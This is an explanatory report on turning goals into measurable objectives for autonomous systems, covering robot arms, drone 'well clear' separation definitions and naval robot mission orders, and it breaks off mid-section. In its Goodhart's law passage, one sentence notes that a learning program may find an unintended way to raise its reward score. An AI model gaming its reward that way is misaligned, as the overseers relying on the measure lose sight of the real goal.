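# Defining objectives and measuring success for unmanned and autonomous systems

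## What it takes to turn a goal into a measurable objective

Unmanned and autonomous systems are machines that do physical work without a person on board, or without a person steering them from moment to moment. Examples include drones, self-driving cars, robot arms and robotic submarines. An unmanned aircraft may have a pilot on the ground who makes every decision, while an autonomous system has software that chooses its own actions within limits that people set. Before anyone can judge such a machine, someone has to decide what it is for, what counts as success and how an observer will tell whether it has succeeded.

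The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) shows how turning a goal into a measurable objective can go wrong, using the example of a robot arm that should pick up a tool without hitting anything else in its workspace. Systems engineers write two requirements, "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool". A tool is an object, so no arm can satisfy both. Replacing "objects" with a list of things to avoid removes the contradiction, but no list can include everything that might turn up on a workbench, and an arm that breaks an unlisted coffee cup would still meet the requirement. Some teams instead delete every detailed statement as "untestable" or "not specific enough", which leaves a goal too general for a designer to work out what the arm needs to do.

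### From goal to success criterion

Turning a goal into a test takes several named steps. The table shows these steps for the robot arm, using invented figures.

| Term | Meaning | For the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What people want from the system, stated broadly | Fetch tools without hurting anyone or breaking anything |
| Objective | The goal restated so that an observer can tell whether the system reached it | Deliver the requested tool and touch nothing else |
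| Measure, or metric | A quantity or category that someone records by a stated procedure | Share of attempts that end in delivery; peak force of any other contact |
| Threshold | The value of a measure that separates acceptable from unacceptable | At least 98% delivered; no other contact above 10 newtons |
| Operating conditions | The places, weather, traffic, tasks and opponents for which people intend the system to work | One indoor bench, up to 20 loose objects, one person working alongside |
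| Success criterion | A measure, a threshold and the conditions under which the system must meet it, taken together | Both thresholds, over 500 attempts at that bench |

Each row adds a decision that is not in the row above. The objective is to touch nothing else, yet the threshold allows a push of up to ten newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. Somebody has decided that such a push does not matter. That may be true for a steel vice, but the same push could spill an open bottle of solvent. The spill would be part of the outcome, meaning what actually happens as a result of the system's operation, whether or not any measure records it.

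US military buyers also use "objective" more narrowly, to mean the value they hope to get beyond the minimum they will accept. A requirement in "threshold/objective format" gives both values.

### Why autonomy makes this harder

Engineers have long known how to write requirements for hardware, power supplies and radios. In the Department of Defense's assessment, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often intractable, and much of the difficulty comes from the lack of a human operator. A military system comes with a concept of operations, which describes how people will use it. Its writers traditionally leave out a great deal because they can rely on human readers to fill the gaps correctly. For example, a driver ordered to keep formation already knows to stop when the others stop and to go round a ditch. When software does the driving, someone has to write these instructions down.

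The same behaviour can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. Contact between the arm and a person's hand is a fault when the arm is reaching across the bench, but may be part of the job when it is handing over a tool. A complete requirement would therefore have to specify the available actions and the circumstances in which each is correct, but its writers do not know in advance what circumstances the system will meet. They can reduce the problem by narrowing the operating conditions, for instance by fencing off the bench, though the department cautions that the resulting requirement may not adequately specify the job.

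The department advises teams to state what the system should do and leave the method open, unless the method itself matters. People who know a task well tend to write their own way of doing it into the requirement, but a machine may have a better way. The department also wants teams to define which decisions the system should make, record the constraints they have assumed and check that the requirements don't conflict.

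Turning a goal into a measurable objective can take a lot of detail. In *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (2021), Charlie Middleton, of a US defence centre that advises on test strategy, imagines a robotic ground vehicle that screens a force of crewed vehicles by warning of threats and jamming them. His first version of a requirement is that the vehicle keep its assigned formation position for 95% of manoeuvre operations. This does not define the position or specify what the vehicle should do when it cannot hold it. Middleton's replacement puts the vehicle 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead of or behind it. The robot must start and stop within ten seconds of that vehicle doing so, match its speed to within 5 metres per second, and send a message giving the reason whenever it is out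 of position.

This is far better, and a tester could work from it, but it still has the robot arm's problem. Another clause requires a vehicle that is out of position to move back at more than 10 metres per second. If the neighbour is moving at 3 metres per second, the speed-matching clause limits the robot to 8, so it cannot obey both. Presumably the catch-up clause should take priority, as a human driver would assume, but the text does not specify this. More detail removes ambiguity but also creates more pairs of clauses that can conflict, which is a good reason to take the department's advice about conflict checks seriously.

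### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

A requirement of this kind leads to measures of performance, such as speed, range and formation spacing, which show how well a component or function works regardless of the mission's result. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the mission succeeded when the system operated in its expected environment with the other systems it depends on. A system can score well on measures of performance and still fail its mission. The Department of Defense lists the failure of an integrated system whose components are "fully functioning" among the risks of poor testing, so some testers build their trials around missions.

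To assess how well the screening vehicle holds its position, Middleton would have testers record three things over time: the vehicle's actual spacing, the spacing it perceived, and the status of its safety warnings. The actual spacing is the ground truth, the reference against which testers score the system's output. If the perceived spacing differs from it, the developers have a perception fault to fix. If the two agree and the vehicle left its position to avoid a real obstacle, it may have worked as intended. Middleton rejects the more obvious measure, the percentage of mission time spent in position, because it would count both cases as the same failure without showing how far out of position the vehicle was or why.

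None of these traces shows whether the vehicle helped the force it was screening. Middleton's measure of effectiveness is the distance over time between the vehicle's actual position and the best position for electronic warfare, given where friends and threats are. A vehicle can keep perfect formation and still be badly placed to jam. To use this measure, someone must first calculate the best position. The measure is also still a distance, while the commander cares whether the crewed vehicles survived. Being well placed to jam is a proxy for their survival, meaning a measure that people use in place of something that is hard to observe.

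### Goal-question-metric

Middleton begins with a requirement and improves it. Victor Basili and his colleagues at the University of Maryland developed a method for software engineering, goal-question-metric, that begins further back. Many attempts to measure software had failed, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*, because their objectives were vague or did not exist. The method forces people to write the goal down before they choose anything to count. With the robot arm as the case, it runs like this:

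1. State the goal in a fixed form. NASA's *Metrics Overview* gives the parts as the purpose of the measurement, the object, the issue and the viewpoint. Basili's own summary, in the University of Maryland's *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm*, ties the result to a particular environment as well. For the arm: to decide whether to install it (purpose), evaluate the arm (object) for harmful contact (issue) from the standpoint of the person beside it (viewpoint), at this bench (environment).
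2. Break the goal into questions that data could answer. How often does the arm touch something other than the tool? How hard? Does it touch people more often when they reach across it?
3. Choose metrics that answer the questions, and write down what results the team expects.
4. Collect the data, then work back up. The metrics answer the questions, and the answers show whether the arm has reached the goal.

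Van Solingen and Berghout's *The Goal/Question/Metric Method* (1999) describes the first three steps as top-down definition and the last as bottom-up interpretation. Interpretation is easy to neglect. If nobody can connect a metric to a question at that stage, it should not have been on the list. The choice of metrics also depends on viewpoint. A production manager looking at the same arm would ask about tools delivered per hour and could end up with an entirely different set of correct metrics.

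The method does not guarantee good metrics. In *Measurements for managing software maintenance*, a group responsible for 8.5 million lines of code, some of it in systems over thirty years old, set a goal of maximising customer satisfaction. One of its questions was how many problems affect the customer, and the metrics for it were the backlog of changes and the reliability of the software. Each step from goal to question to metric is reasonable, but neither metric measures what customers think.

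It also leaves open whose goals to start from. Van Solingen and Berghout would have the developers supply most of the knowledge, since they understand the process best. That is sensible when a software team is measuring its own work, but it relies on a narrow group of people when the machine will share a pavement with the public.

### From stakeholders' values to system requirements

In June 2021 the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, approved a standard that starts with bystanders. International standards bodies adopted it the following year as part 7000 of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), and most people call it IEEE 7000. It sets out five processes: exploring the context of use, eliciting and ranking ethical values, defining ethical requirements, designing against risks to them, and managing transparency throughout. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*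 (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) is the fullest short account. It is an insider's account, since Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard and the case studies are mostly from her own team.

The project team first describes how and where people will use the system. Then the team and a wide group of stakeholders answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy. Which values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale? How would it affect the character of the people it reaches in the long run? Which principles do team members think are important enough to preserve in society? Across three case studies, stakeholders named 16 to 19 values each on average. For one Viennese telemedicine company, students found 54 ways the platform might violate a value and 63 ways it might promote one.

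The team sorts this material into core values, such as privacy, and value qualities. Value qualities are the concrete forms a core value takes in the setting, such as informed consent. Stakeholders rarely name all the qualities, so analysts add the missing ones from law and philosophy. Managers and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values.

Engineers translate values into what the standard calls ethical value requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler, for example, derive from privacy and informed consent the requirement that a user can consent "in an easy and informed way", where informed means that the information is instantly accessible and that laypeople can understand it. For each requirement, the engineers identify threats that could prevent its fulfilment and address each threat with a control, which is an ordinary system requirement. If the threat is a consent text too long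 for a phone screen, the control might be a limit on its length. Where health or security is at stake, the engineers also estimate the likelihood and damage of each threat and document the risk that remains. A numbered record, the Value Register, links every control to the value it protects, so that an auditor can check why any feature is there.

Some requirements never reach the engineers. A fashion retailer planned an app that would let older customers call for help, but the app would have been useless unless the shop hired enough staff to respond. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this staffing requirement.

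The same shop also shows how easily the starting point shifts. Students who had read a standard list of ethical values before analysing the app decided that the main issue was privacy. Others, who had not seen the list and had talked to the customers, decided it was helpfulness. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that lists prime people. That may be right, but the conversations with customers could explain the difference by themselves. Either way, the choice of whom to ask changed the objective before anyone had measured anything.

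IEEE 7000 is stronger on tracing values than on measuring them. The objective "Laypeople can understand it" has no measure until someone picks the laypeople, a comprehension test and a pass mark. The standard lets teams attach numerical thresholds to ethical value requirements, and certifiers can use these later, but each team has to devise its own. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), an earlier overview, lists the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is among the open challenges. The ranking also puts privacy before helpfulness without specifying how much delay in getting help is acceptable for a given gain in privacy.

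### Four ways a measure can mislead

Neither procedure rules out a bad measure. Psychologists, who cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures the property it is named after. A robot's safety and competence cannot be observed directly either, and a metric with "safety" in its name may have little to do with injuries or near misses.

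Often the problem is that the measure is only a proxy for the goal. The software group's customers could be unhappy with a product that had no backlog of changes. Proxies are hard to avoid, and some are very good, but someone has to check how closely each one tracks what it stands for.

A measure can also omit part of the goal. If testers count only unwanted contacts, a robot arm that never moves gets a perfect score.

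Even a sound measure can give results that hold only in the laboratory if the test conditions are unrepresentative. The Department of Defense warns that testers overestimate a system when they feed its components only ideal inputs, without the noise and delay of real hardware.

The last way is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once officials use them for control. More generally, a measure that tracks a goal may stop tracking it once people aim for the measure itself. A maintenance team whose bonus depends on the backlog can close requests without fixing anything. A Software Engineering Institute technical note on measurement programmes (2001) covers the problem in a section titled "Motivating the Wrong Behavior". The problem can also arise without any motive, as when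 a learning program finds an unintended way to raise its reward function, the numerical score its designers gave it to maximise.

These faults come to light at different times. A careful reader can find a proxy or an omission before any trial by comparing the definition with the goal. Finding unrepresentative conditions requires comparing the test with the field. Optimisation is the hardest fault to catch early, because the measure may have agreed with the goal in all the data available when it was chosen. Adding a second measure helps, because the motionless arm fails once testers count deliveries as well as contacts. But the designers of the next arm can then optimise for both measures and still neglect anything that neither one records.

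## Defining a safe distance between drones and other aircraft

US aviation rules require pilots to give way to aircraft that have the right of way, and not to pass over, under or ahead of them "unless well clear". The rules do not give a distance, so applying them requires human judgment. The pilot looks at the other aircraft, judges its speed and heading, and decides how much room is enough. *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation* (Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes, 2011) suggests that the vagueness was probably intentional, because it leaves pilots free to use their judgment.

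A drone has no pilot aboard to judge its distance from other aircraft. It relies on a detect-and-avoid system, which combines sensors with software that tracks other traffic and helps the remote pilot or the autopilot stay away from it. The system's designers need a definition of a safe distance to aim for, and its testers need one to classify each encounter as a success or failure. In 2009 a workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defined "well clear" as keeping far enough away that nobody has to start a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found this definition hard to apply. Collision-avoidance systems differ in when they react, so the meaning of well clear would change with the equipment aboard and with each new version of the software.

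### Turning well clear into a level of risk

Air traffic controllers use fixed minimum distances between aircraft, which aviation authorities choose to keep the risk of collision acceptable. Weibel and colleagues argued that well clear is also a separation standard, but one the drone is responsible for keeping. Its boundary should then lie where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable, and researchers can use simulation to look for it.

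The researchers counted near mid-air collisions instead of actual ones. A near mid-air collision happens when the centres of two aircraft pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically (about 150 by 30 metres). They assumed that every near collision is equally likely to become a real one, which makes the count a usable proxy for collision risk. That assumption is weakest when aircraft differ greatly in size. Two airliners whose centres pass 90 ft apart fill much more of the gap than a light aircraft and a small drone.

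The simulated flights came from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are near each other. The laboratory had built this one from a year of US radar data on aircraft flying under visual flight rules, where pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding one another. The calculation had four steps:

1. Put the drone at the centre of a cylinder 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in radius and 2,000 ft high, and start another aircraft somewhere on the cylinder's surface.
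2. Draw both flight paths from the model and let them run, with nobody taking avoiding action.
3. Record every relative position the two aircraft pass through, and whether they end in a near collision.
4. Repeat for ten million pairs, then find the share of encounters through each position that went on to a near collision.

An aircraft 4,000 ft directly ahead of the drone, at the same height, had a 10% chance of a near collision. The line marking 5% risk ran about 8,000 ft ahead of the drone but only 3,000 ft to the sides and behind, because most of the dangerous traffic came from the front. It extended about 200 ft vertically. Weibel and colleagues proposed a preliminary boundary along this line, with the vertical limit widened to 300 ft as a margin.

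The paper uses 5% because it was the lowest risk the simulation could map. It acknowledges that even ten million encounters left too little data to draw the 1% line in the horizontal plane. The method converts a level of risk into a distance, but the paper leaves the proper level to a wider analysis of how many collisions are tolerable in the airspace.

### Modified tau and the adopted definition

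A fixed distance does not account for how quickly two aircraft are approaching each other. Two aircraft 8,000 ft apart have seconds to act if they are flying head-on, but may be in no danger if they are flying side by side. Engineers therefore often measure separation in time. The simplest measure, called tau, is the distance between the aircraft divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, already uses tau.

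Tau fails when aircraft close slowly, as Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria*, explain. Suppose two aircraft on nearly parallel courses approach each other at 10 ft per second. A 35-second limit would not register a problem until they were 350 ft apart, and by then one sharp turn could bring them together. TCAS deals with this by using modified tau, which adds a minimum distance:

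modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the current horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is their closing speed and D is the minimum distance. As r shrinks towards D, modified tau falls to zero, however slowly the aircraft are closing. When they are closer than D, modified tau is defined as zero.

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, adopted a definition of well clear for large drones with D set at 4,000 ft. Hardy, Jack and Hoffler, in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*, give its values. A drone has lost well clear when these three conditions hold at the same moment:

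- Modified tau is between 0 and 35 seconds.
- The aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft (1.2 km) of each other horizontally if both kept their present course and speed.
- They are now within 450 ft (137 metres) of each other vertically.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are on a collision course, closing at 300 ft per second. At 12,000 ft apart, modified tau is (144,000,000 − 16,000,000) / (12,000 × 300), or 35.6 seconds, so they are still well clear. At 11,800 ft it is 34.8 seconds, so they are no longer well clear. The boundary for this closing speed is about 11,850 ft. For the aircraft closing at 10 ft per second, it is about 4,180 ft, compared with 350 ft under plain tau.

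The 4,000 ft in the second condition is a predicted miss distance, so an aircraft can breach it while still much farther away. Suppose another aircraft is 10,000 ft ahead of the drone and 4,500 ft to one side, and approaches along a line parallel to the drone's at a relative speed of 320 ft per second. Modified tau is 32.6 seconds, which is within the limit, but the two would pass 4,500 ft apart, so the drone remains well clear. If their relative course then swings inwards by three degrees, the predicted miss distance falls to about 3,970 ft, and the drone is no longer well clear even though the aircraft are no closer together. Similarly, the drone can stay well clear by turning early onto a heading that gives a predicted miss distance of more than 4,000 ft, even if it is not yet that far from the other aircraft's track.

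### How the values were chosen

The adopted values are not those of the 2011 study. A US government research panel later compared several candidates, and Johnson and colleagues simulated three versions at NASA:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified tau | 30 s | 35 s | 35 s |
| Horizontal distance | 6,000 ft | 4,000 ft | 4,000 ft |
| Vertical distance | 475 ft | 700 ft | 450 ft |
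| Time to reach the same height | 20 s | not used | not used |

The panel had tuned versions A and B to the same risk, a 1.5% chance of a near collision if nobody took avoiding action, yet the two look very different. A wide, flat volume and a narrow, tall one can have the same average risk, so choosing between them requires some other criterion.

RTCA adopted the values in version C, which is version B with the vertical limit cut from 700 ft to 450 ft. The limit was cut because air traffic controllers accept 500 ft of vertical separation between an aircraft flying under visual rules and one flying under instrument rules. With a 700 ft limit, a drone would treat that ordinary separation as a violation and might manoeuvre to escape it, which would disrupt nearby traffic.

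There was also pressure to make the limit larger, because well clear should be wide enough that a drone does not set off TCAS in the other aircraft. Weibel and colleagues found that TCAS, at the altitude they simulated, alerts when aircraft will cross within 600 ft vertically. They warned that any smaller limit would produce a substantial number of alerts. A limit large enough to prevent this cannot also be below 500 ft. Hardy and colleagues state the requirement more narrowly, as avoiding "corrective" advisories, which tell a pilot to change the aircraft's vertical path. That leaves more room for a compromise, but the 450 ft figure still favours the controllers.

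A drawback of the change is that some encounters count as a loss of well clear later. For example, an aircraft on a converging course 600 ft above the drone and descending at 2,000 ft per minute will be within 100 ft vertically in 15 seconds. Under version A, this is already a loss of well clear because the aircraft will reach the drone's height in 18 seconds. It is also one under version B because 600 ft is less than 700 ft. Under version C, it becomes one only 4.5 seconds later, when the gap has shrunk to 450 ft.

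A good system would have warned its operator earlier than that. Johnson and colleagues separately tested alerts at 70, 90 and 110 seconds of modified tau. For aircraft closing at 300 ft per second, a 90-second alert begins at about 27,600 ft, more than twice as far away as the boundary. An earlier alert gives the operator more time, but more of the aircraft that trigger it would have stayed well clear anyway. Johnson and colleagues therefore set out to measure the share of alerts that were not followed by a loss of well clear. Operators who see too many such alerts may stop taking alerts seriously.

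### Measuring whether a system helps

Once a boundary is defined, testers can run a detect-and-avoid system through many simulated encounters to see how much difference it makes. The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it is not. In a hypothetical example, if 400 encounters in a million end in a collision without the system and 20 in a million do with it, the risk ratio is 0.05. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference. A ratio above 1 means it increases the risk of collision, which can happen because a manoeuvre that avoids one aircraft may create a new conflict.

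The ratio does not measure how safe the airspace is, because a system that prevents 95% of collisions where encounters are common may allow more collisions than one that prevents 80% where encounters are rare. To find the number of collisions per flight hour, Johnson and colleagues also needed to know how often drones would meet other aircraft. They simulated thousands of drone missions, totalling tens of thousands of flight hours, in traffic reconstructed from air defence radar. The traffic covered 24 days in 2012, with about 23,000 flights a day.

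The paper defines the risk ratio in terms of collisions, but the rate it supplies for the denominator is the rate at which drones without any avoidance system would lose well clear. Testers can also form a valid ratio from losses of well clear, which is easier to estimate because such losses are much more common than collisions. But that ratio measures how well a system keeps drones well clear, not how well it prevents collisions. One system might often stray slightly over the boundary but almost never come near a collision, while another might rarely cross the boundary but fail badly when it did. Testers would need both ratios to compare the two systems fairly.

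### Smaller boundaries for weaker sensors and small drones

The 35-second definition assumes a capable aircraft. RTCA's first standard covered drones flying at 40 to 200 knots below 10,000 ft that could turn at least 3 degrees per second. It also required them to carry a radar that could detect aircraft that do not transmit their position. Many drones cannot spare the weight and power for such a radar.

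Hardy and colleagues worked out how much of the burden comes from the definition. They simulated a drone meeting another aircraft head-on, with the other aircraft flying at 170 knots, faster than 95% of the aircraft that do not transmit. The drone turned away at 3 degrees per second, and they recorded how far away the other aircraft had to be when the turn began for the drone to stay well clear. They repeated this for many drone speeds and several definitions. The table gives the shortest distance for each definition across the drone speeds tested.

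| Horizontal distance in the definition | Modified tau limit | Shortest distance at which to start turning | Drone speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ft | 35 s | 3.38 nautical miles | 59 knots |
| 4,000 ft | 15 s | 2.67 nautical miles | 97 knots |
| 4,000 ft | 0 s | 2.43 nautical miles | 131 knots |
| 1,500 ft | 35 s | 2.71 nautical miles | 37 knots |
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 1.87 nautical miles | 71 knots |
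| 1,500 ft | 0 s | 1.52 nautical miles | 119 knots |

Even at its best speed, a drone under the adopted definition has to start turning more than 6 km from the other aircraft, and the radar must detect that aircraft even earlier. Removing the time limit and reducing the required separation to 1,500 ft lets the drone start turning at less than half that range. Below about 40 knots, a drone takes so long to move 4,000 ft out of the way that the time limit makes no difference, and only a smaller required separation would help.

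For drones with weaker sensors, the later definition is a cylinder that extends 2,200 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, with no time limit. Based on the figures in the table, such a drone at its best speed could begin its turn between 1.5 and 2.4 nautical miles away. NASA researchers compared four candidate definitions for these aircraft and found that they gave similar safety but different alerting. When candidates are similarly safe, it makes sense to choose by the sensor range they require and how often they trigger a warning to the operator.

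Small drones needed a separate definition, and the one in common use extends 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically. Many of them fly within a few hundred feet of the ground, where a vertical limit of 450 ft would cover most of the airspace they use. The original simulations also did not represent small drones, because Weibel and colleagues based the drone's flight path on records of conventional aircraft. They noted that the results might not hold for a drone that flew much more slowly or climbed much faster.

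The same phrase therefore has three definitions. A pass 3,000 ft from a light aircraft at the same height is a violation for a large drone but acceptable for one with a weaker radar. The pilot of the light aircraft would see little reason for the difference. Part of the justification is that a drone can't reliably keep to a boundary beyond the range of its sensors, so such a boundary would protect nobody. But this makes the definition depend on what the equipment can do as well as what is safe, so each reduction in distance needs its own evidence on collision risk.

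### What the number gained and what it lost

The main gain is that two testers with the same flight data will now agree on whether a drone stayed well clear. They can run millions of encounters, compare rival systems and check whether a software update made things worse. None of this was possible when the answer depended on the individual pilot. Regulators had already accepted this kind of testing for TCAS, so there was also a path to approval.

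The definition loses some of a pilot's judgment, and this is easiest to see near its limits. Two aircraft flying side by side at the same height and speed, 3,900 ft apart, are no longer well clear, though they might continue like that for an hour without danger. An aircraft 460 ft above a drone and descending towards it at 1,000 ft per minute is still well clear, but could be within 100 ft vertically in 22 seconds. A pilot would worry about the second situation and probably ignore the first. Pilots also leave extra room behind a heavy jet because of the turbulent air in its wake. Weibel and colleagues left wakes out of their model but acknowledged that a complete definition would need them. Britain's "careful and competent" standard for self-driving vehicles also starts from human judgment, but keeps more of it in the wording.

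Some of the loss comes from using simple shapes, and better mathematics could recover it. Weibel and colleagues suggest having the drone avoid any situation whose calculated risk is too high, without first converting that risk into feet and seconds. Researchers had used a similar approach to design new logic for TCAS. Weibel and colleagues' proposal would remove the sharp edges, but a remote pilot can picture 4,000 ft much more easily than a probability computed from a model.

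It would also depend on the encounter model even more than the existing numbers do. The 2011 simulation used conventional aircraft that encountered each other at random at 7,500 ft. Many drones will circle over one spot or fly back and forth in a grid, so they will meet other traffic at different angles and rates. Johnson and colleagues included missions like these, but they left out days when bad weather affected traffic. They also counted only aircraft with a working transponder, the radio device that replies to radar, so their count omits the aircraft that are hardest for a drone to detect.

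An error in the model may partly cancel in a risk ratio, because the same encounters appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but it does not cancel this way in an estimate of collisions per flight hour or in a boundary tuned to a 1.5% risk. If drones move into airspace with a different mix of traffic, the risk at the 4,000 ft boundary will no longer be the one its designers calculated.

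### US rules in December 2026

Drone companies want to fly close to the ground and beyond the sight of any operator. The current rule for small drones does not specify a safe distance from other aircraft. Under eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone must yield to all other aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of them "unless well clear", the same words used in the rule for pilots. An operator needs a waiver or exemption from the FAA to fly beyond visual line of sight, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. To get one, the operator has to show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

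The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108, in August 2025. By law it has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that, as of 3 December, the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July.

The proposal deals mainly with who must give way. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the debate in January, says that drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft by default. They would have to yield to any aircraft that broadcasts its position through the standard system, ADS-B Out, or an approved alternative device. They would also have to yield in the controlled airspace around busy airports, to aircraft taking off or landing, and over the most densely populated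 areas. The notice gives no separation distance. In a summary of the 2025 proposal, the FAA says that the data services meant to keep drones apart from other traffic would have to meet industry standards. Figures such as 4,000 ft or 2,200 ft are therefore more likely to apply through those standards than through the rule itself.

It is much easier to establish whether an aircraft is broadcasting than whether it is well clear, and a drone can expect to detect broadcasting aircraft cheaply. But basing right of way on broadcasting also changes the objective, because drones would need equipment to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only around the busiest airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone could fully obey the right-of-way rule and still pass very close to a glider without a transmitter, because the glider pilot would be responsible for avoiding the drone.

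Pilots may not be able to see and avoid drones reliably. AOPA (2025), the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study of how well pilots of crewed aircraft can spot small drones near airports. The chance of seeing one was far below 50% in every case modelled, and well under 10% for drones of the size that hobbyists fly. AOPA has an interest in the outcome because it represents the people who would have to yield or buy the equipment, but the point does not depend on that. The argument for a numerical definition began with the fact that a drone has no pilot on board to see and avoid other aircraft. The proposal would return that task to a human in the situations where the human is least likely to manage it.

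AOPA wants right of way to stay tied to manoeuvrability, as it has been for decades, and points out that many drones, unlike aeroplanes, can stop and hover. It also disputes how empty low-level airspace is, since crop sprayers, seaplanes, emergency services and pipeline or power-line inspectors all work below 500 ft, often away from the airports where drones would have to look out for them. The disagreement is partly about the encounter rate, so better traffic data could narrow it, but radar data on ordinary traffic at several thousand feet would not be enough.

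More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Some objected that drones would need expensive and unproven detection equipment, while others wanted every low-flying aircraft to carry a transmitter. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 ft but decided against proposing it because of the cost. In January it asked instead about cheaper portable devices, including whether they can warn the user when they stop working. A pilot whose transmitter failed without warning would lose the right of way and not know it.

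## Mission orders for naval robots with success, failure and exception defined

A tester can tell from a few seconds of flight data whether a drone stayed well clear of another aircraft. The success of a robot that a navy sends out alone is harder to judge, because the robot has a series of jobs to do, some beyond radio range, and people want it to do them lawfully. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, including Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee, have spent many years working out how to write orders for such robots in a form that people can check before launch.

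In *Meaningful Metrics for Demonstrating Ethical Supervision of Unmanned Systems*, a short workshop outline, Brutzman and Blais (2021) complain that too many AI systems have ill-defined metrics that do not match their ambitious goals. They say engineers take the measurements they know how to take, then draw conclusions that are too broad. They argue that anyone making a claim must be able to answer the question "How do you measure that?" Because they find general metrics elusive, they would begin with one particular system. Its designers should define a meaningful objective, find measurable signs of success and failure, and collect test cases to rerun whenever the software, the supervisor or the mission changes.

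*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report sponsored by the arms manufacturer Raytheon, examines whether a robot can correctly follow human orders. It does not try to measure whether an action is ethical, which it leaves to people and the law. A commander should be confident that the robot will do what it is told and will not do what it is forbidden. This narrows the broad goal of fighting lawfully to an objective of obeying well-checked orders. A robot that perfectly carried out an unlawful order would meet that objective, so the method depends on the navy's existing rules and chain of command to stop such an order from being issued.

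### How the orders work

A mission is a graph of tasks. Each task ends in success, failure or exception, and the orders specify the next task for each outcome. Constraints apply to single tasks or to the whole mission. They include areas to avoid, time limits and actions that need a person's permission. In one example mission, an underwater robot searches two areas and takes a water sample. It must stay either 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, and it must keep 1,000 metres away from any vessel it detects on the surface.

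The structure is deliberately simple. In the 1990s the school's first robotic submarine, Phoenix, imitated a human commander by reasoning from rules and facts to choose its next action. It worked well at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such a mission correct in advance. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of steps and branches so they could work through every possible outcome before launch.

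Those missions could end only in success or failure. The group added the exception in the early 2010s, when it began to write ethical constraints into the orders. Until then, a robot that could continue only by breaking a rule had to report failure, just like one that could not find its target. The third outcome lets the orders assign a different next task in each case.

The meaning of "exception" has since become less precise. In the group's account of the logic, it means that the robot is about to breach a constraint. In the mission diagrams it means any "unexpected problem", and in a test program it means an abort. A robot about to enter a forbidden zone and a robot with a broken motor may therefore produce the same report. Only the first case is evidence of whether the constraints work, so an evaluator would need to count the two separately.

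Preparing a mission takes five steps:

1. Planners draw the tasks as a diagram, with three exits from each.
2. They write the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, whose vocabulary follows naval usage. The result is a structured text file that an officer can read and that software can convert into a particular robot's commands.
3. Software checks the syntax, which catches missing fields, misspelt task names and numbers outside the permitted range.
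4. Software translates the orders into the terms of the Mission Execution Ontology and looks for contradictions. An ontology here is a formal list of concepts, with rules about how they relate.
5. People rehearse the mission. In the simplest version, a program prints each task and a person types in the outcome, playing the part of the robot. A simulator called AUV Workbench can add the physics of the vehicle.

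The command language can express a proper threshold. In one hypothetical order, a robot must search a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres with a detection probability of 0.8. The robot can't observe that probability, so it would have to calculate it from the path it took and an assumption about how well its sensors work.

The ontology requires a mission to start with exactly one task, and any constraint on the mission applies to every task in it. A vehicle can perform a mission only if it can carry out every task and detect when it is about to breach any constraint. If the orders require a robot to stay 1,000 metres from other vessels and it has no sensor that reaches that far, a check against these rules should reject the orders.

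This rule proved hard to enforce. The group had difficulty expressing "every task" and "every constraint" in the ontology's language, which also treats missing information as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded whether the robot can detect vessels at 1,000 metres, the software will not infer that it can't. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues still listed formal definitions of vehicles, their features and constraints as future work.

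The Naval Postgraduate School's project website, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, publishes the queries that the researchers run on each mission. One lists the tasks and their branches, another finds the first task, and a third looks for tasks that could lead back to themselves. These queries are useful for checking a mission's structure. The site leaves checking that a mission contains the ethical constraints it needs to future queries, although it also includes a summary of a 2022 paper that uses the phrase "queried proofs of ethical correctness".

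### Three requirements for a commander's trust

The group wants a commander to be able to foresee what the robot will do, and sets three requirements for this:

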